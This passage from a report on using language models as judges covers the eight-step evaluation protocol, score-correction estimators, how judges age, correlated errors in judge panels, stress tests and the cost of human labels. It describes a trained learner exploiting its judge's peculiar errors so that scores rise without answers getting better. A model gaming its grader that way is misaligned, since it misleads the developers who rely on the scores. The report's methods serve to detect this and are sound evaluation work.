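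Even a stable judge would be accurate only about the learner it helped produce, and a different judge might have produced a better one. A judge's low error rate can also mean that training has made answers easier to grade without making them more useful. In a later review, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) add that such feedback effects often appear as distribution shift, a change in the data. A developer who sees only the shift could blame users for a change that its own judge caused.

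### A protocol in eight steps

An evaluation that accounts for the feedback has to examine the generator, the judge and the learner together. The steps below draw on separate lines of research, and no study seems to have tested them as a whole.

1. Declare the lineage of the data and the judges. The company lists the generator, every judge, their base models and any model whose verdicts trained a judge. This catches a judge that is related to the learner only through its training data. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, would also label each piece of evidence as observed, computed or generated. A second model's approval of an answer is generated evidence, even if it arrives through a trusted software tool.

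2. Keep the training judge apart from the evaluation judge. An unrelated evaluation judge can detect that the learner has fitted its training judge's peculiar errors. It cannot detect errors that the two judges share.

3. Have every judge score every candidate. Comparing different judges on the same learner, as the family-preference estimator does, separates a judge's favouritism from the learner's quality.

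4. Refresh the anchor set, the sample of graded outputs that the company uses to test and correct its judges. After each round, people or an exact check grade a random sample of the new learner's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. This catches changes in the judge's error rates like the one in the example.

5. Swap the order and neutralise the style. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and then again after another model has rewritten both answers in a common style. If the learner's lead shrinks after the rewriting, style may have contributed to it.

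6. Train a control learner without judge selection. For each prompt, the company picks one of the generator's four answers at random and keeps all other settings the same. Suppose the plumber accepts 62% of the control's answers and 65% of the selected learner's, while the judge accepts 63% and 76%. Selection has gained 3 points according to the plumber and 13 according to the judge. Without the control, the company could mistake the benefit of training on any of the generator's text for a benefit of selection.

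7. Count artifacts in kept and rejected answers to the same prompts. If 30% of the generator's answers use numbered lists and a list gives an answer 1.5 times the selection weight, about 37% of the kept answers will have lists. A thousand prompts are enough to detect that. A phrase in 1% of answers with the same advantage would appear about 13 times among the kept answers instead of 10, which could easily be chance, so the company should add up rare features over several rounds.

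8. Stop when the judge and the anchor set diverge. In the example, the judge's raw score is 2 points above the plumber's before training and 11 points above it afterward. With 200 anchor answers in each round, the 9-point change has a standard error of about 4.3 points, which is just enough to justify a halt. This catches training that improves the score more than it improves the answers.

The company can also overuse its anchor set. Suppose it trains for ten rounds, has people grade 200 answers in each, and releases the version with the highest grade. If all ten versions are equally good, chance will make the released version look about 5 points better than it is. The company therefore needs to test that version on a set of graded answers it did not use to make the choice.

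### Correcting the score with fresh anchors

The anchor set can also correct the published score. The simplest method is prediction-powered inference, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\big(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\big)$$

The first term is the judge's average verdict $\tilde{s}$ on $N$ answers that only the judge has graded. The second is the average of the true verdict $s$ minus the judge's verdict on $n$ anchor answers. If the judge accepts 76% of 5,000 new answers, and the plumber's rate on the anchor set is 11 points lower than the judge's, the estimate is 65%. With the out-of-date anchor set from before training, the difference would be only 2 points and the estimate 74%, an error that changing the formula wouldn't fix.

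A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get, relying almost entirely on the human labels when the verdicts are nearly useless. The medical-testing formula, by contrast, divides by $J$ (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so a judge with a small $J$ produces a very large correction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested these methods on multiple-choice questions, where the true accuracy is known. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. "Shared" means one set of estimated error rates was used for both models, and "separate" means each model had its own.

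| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Raw judge | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 | 14.9 |

In biology, Gemma had a small lead, but after the shared correction Qwen appeared to be far ahead, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19 points. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated its lead. These problems arose because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 0 means that the verdicts carry no information. A judge from Gemma's own family, Gemma 4 31B, also picked the wrong winner before correction.

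These models had not been trained against the judges. The error rates differed because the models were different. A company comparing its new learner with last year's therefore cannot assume that one calibration fits both, even if no feedback has occurred.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, the difference between them, and intervals for both. A difference clearly above or below zero is a warning against using shared error rates, but a small difference does not show that using them is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a definite lead for Qwen when the models were nearly tied. Fiedler also wants reports to name the estimator, give the size of the calibration set and state which sources of chance the interval covers. When the diagnostics look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking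 for a more favourable estimator.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. An extended version lets those rates vary between kinds of output, which would suit a judge that fails mainly on one kind, such as answers about boilers.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Cheap verdicts cannot replace many human labels if the judge is weaker than the model it grades. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts and an unbiased estimate, a judge can multiply the value of $n$ human labels by at most

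$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the learner answers correctly, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The judge then at most doubles the value of the labels, however many verdicts it gives.

A judge can agree with the truth most of the time and still contribute little. If a learner is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but it gives no information about which answers are wrong.

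In the repair company's example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.5 before training, so 200 labels from the plumber are worth about 400. After the judge's specificity falls to 0.50, $\rho^2$ is about 0.2 and the same number of labels is worth about 250. The company therefore needs more human grading as its judge becomes less reliable.

Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible saving in labels stayed below a factor of two in nearly all of their tests, including GPT-4's grading of chatbots on MT-Bench. The exceptions were strong judges grading much weaker models. The limit is also looser when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the learner could multiply the value of the labels by up to four.

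A fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge answers true-or-false questions itself and marks candidates against its own answers. If every candidate is right wherever the judge is right, candidates differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks correct answers to those questions as wrong, so the most accurate candidate gets the lowest score.

Correcting a judge's scores with the medical-testing formula can give a less precise estimate than using no judge. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to estimate a judge's error rates with using the same labels to grade the learner's answers directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can give the more precise estimate. None of seven judges achieved this on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers,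 although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval. PPI++ avoids this problem when the anchor answers come from the learner under test, because it uses the human grades of those answers both directly and to correct the judge.

### How judges age

Even without feedback, a judge can become less accurate because it has to grade newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three open models as judges, each with three methods. The judges learned from pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, that older and weaker models had written to olympiad-style mathematics problems. Singh and colleagues then tested them on pairs from newer and stronger models.

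All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the newer answers did better on those answers than the old judges, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On the older answers, they lost at most 3.3 points compared with the old judges, and some gained. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers takes less compute than training a new one, and it cut a Llama judge's drop on newer answers from 5.5 points to 2.9.

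In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points. An anchor set that pairs training questions with new answers could therefore overstate a fine-tuned judge's accuracy.

The generators in this experiment had not been trained against the judges, so the figures measure only the effect of ageing, and feedback could add to that effect. Age and strength also changed together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar style from the effect of mistakes that are harder to spot.

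Scores from before and after a judge is updated aren't directly comparable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) predicted that scores for single answers would shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. A company that replaces its evaluation judge can have both the old and new judges grade the same round, so that it doesn't mistake stricter grading for a decline in the learner's performance.

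### Panels with fewer independent votes than judges

Many researchers use several judges from different companies and take a majority vote. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The number of effectively independent votes is

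$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. More judges with the same correlation could never bring it above about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, while a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns predicted about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the simulated accuracy.

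The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, and on two similar datasets it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer needs human labels to find the best judge. Without them, a panel can still be a sensible choice, since earlier work found that panels beat the average judge. People also disagreed on many of the items, and Kohli counts a judge as wrong whenever it differs from the human majority, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that many people chose.

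*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they were from different companies, so the best available judges may also be the least independent.

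Kim and colleagues then used some models' answers as the key for grading the other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted mistakes it shared with them. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models. The researchers recommend calibrating every pair of judge and model against known answers.

Awuni and colleagues found that the make-up of a panel of judges still affects the result, changing 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across model families. Having every judge score every candidate shows such differences, but it can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes.

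### Stress tests before the judge is used

Some judge failures can be detected before a learner is trained. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organisation RAND that alters answers in controlled ways. One test rewrites an answer so that the judge should give the opposite verdict. Others change the spacing, paraphrase the text or change its length, none of which should affect the verdict. The tool also submits the same answer repeatedly to check whether the verdict changes.

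None of the judges was reliable on all four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks included changes to layout, such as blank lines and indentation, and on two of those the judges' average score was lowest on these changes, lower than on changes to wording. Judges also did worse with a six-point scale for student essays than with yes-or-no verdicts about safety. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 records of AI agents' work that the tool had edited to break the rules, and correctly passed 15 of the 16 edited to comply.

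With 16 cases, the 95% interval for that detection rate runs from about 44% to 86%, and most of the other tests used only ten examples. These samples are too small to rank the judges, but the results are a reason to test one's own judge. Models also wrote the test cases, and people had to correct 14 of the 16 rule-breaking records, so a stress test can contain generated errors like any other synthetic data.

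Simple audits are worth doing first. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* sets out six stages, each with a decision rule, and an early stage checks for missing, impossible or constant scores. In the paper's dental hygiene project, the process exposed truncated answers from one student model and hallucination warnings from one judge that no other judge supported. A later stage tests whether the choice between models holds under different judges. One student led in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and measure, but the lead was not clear enough to meet the paper's rule, and the truncated answers accounted for part of the lead.

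### When simpler practice is enough

Many projects don't need the full protocol. If a program can check the result, the developer should use the program. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that self-improving agents need deterministic checks, which always give the same verdict on the same input. Training can lower a judge's specificity, but not that of a lookup of washer sizes in a manufacturer's table. The learner can still exploit whatever the check leaves out, such as whether the instructions are clear, so a person should occasionally read the outputs even when the check is exact.

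Large differences in quality also need less care. In the translation study by Xu and colleagues, three biased judges agreed on the order of three models that were far apart in quality. But no margin is safe for every judge. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the truth 85% of the time for each of two models, it could in the worst case reverse a true lead of almost 30 points. Real errors are rarely so one-sided, and a modest anchor set can show whether they are. A lead of one or two points needs more care, because nearly every bias described in this report is at least that large in some setting.

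In the third case, the company is choosing between two prompt templates for an internal draft. A wrong choice does little harm, and the company can reverse it the next week. A single round of filtering also gives errors less opportunity to grow than a repeated loop. Swapping the order and recording the lineage take almost no effort, so they make sense even here. The control learner and the fresh anchor set are worth adding when the company plans to repeat the loop, publish a close comparison or rely on the answers for safety.

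### The cost and limits of human anchors

At the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimated for crowd workers, 200 human labels cost only $260 a round. Labels from a plumber would cost more, and labels from a doctor far more. With 200 labels, a rate near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the company could not distinguish its real gain of 5 points from no gain. Detecting the gain four times out of five would take about 1,500 labels in each round, or around half as many if using a judge makes each label as informative as two.

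Expert time is also hard to obtain repeatedly. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts grade models on business decisions, notes that a different group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. As the organisation loses access to the original experts, it cannot feasibly add newer models without repeating the whole study. In a training loop, a change of graders between rounds could be mistaken for a change in the learner. Having the new graders regrade some old answers would help to tell the two apart.

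Human grading errors also distort the anchor set's scores. If graders randomly give the wrong verdict 10% of the time, true rates of 60% and 65% appear as 58% and 62%, so a 5-point gain shrinks to 4. Using several graders per answer can reduce this distortion. But if most people share a preference with the judge, the judge's score and the anchor set's will rise together, and the stopping rule will never apply.

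Using a model to fill in missing human grades saves money but makes the evaluation depend less on human judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, human experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model.

When experts disagree, a judge's agreement with them should be compared with their agreement with one another, not with perfect agreement. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* proposes keeping a judge if the two levels of agreement are statistically indistinguishable, although its researchers have not yet carried out that stage. If experts grade very few answers, almost any judge will pass because the uncertainty intervals are so wide. A developer can avoid this by deciding in advance how large a shortfall in agreement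 to tolerate, then having experts grade enough answers to rule out a larger one.
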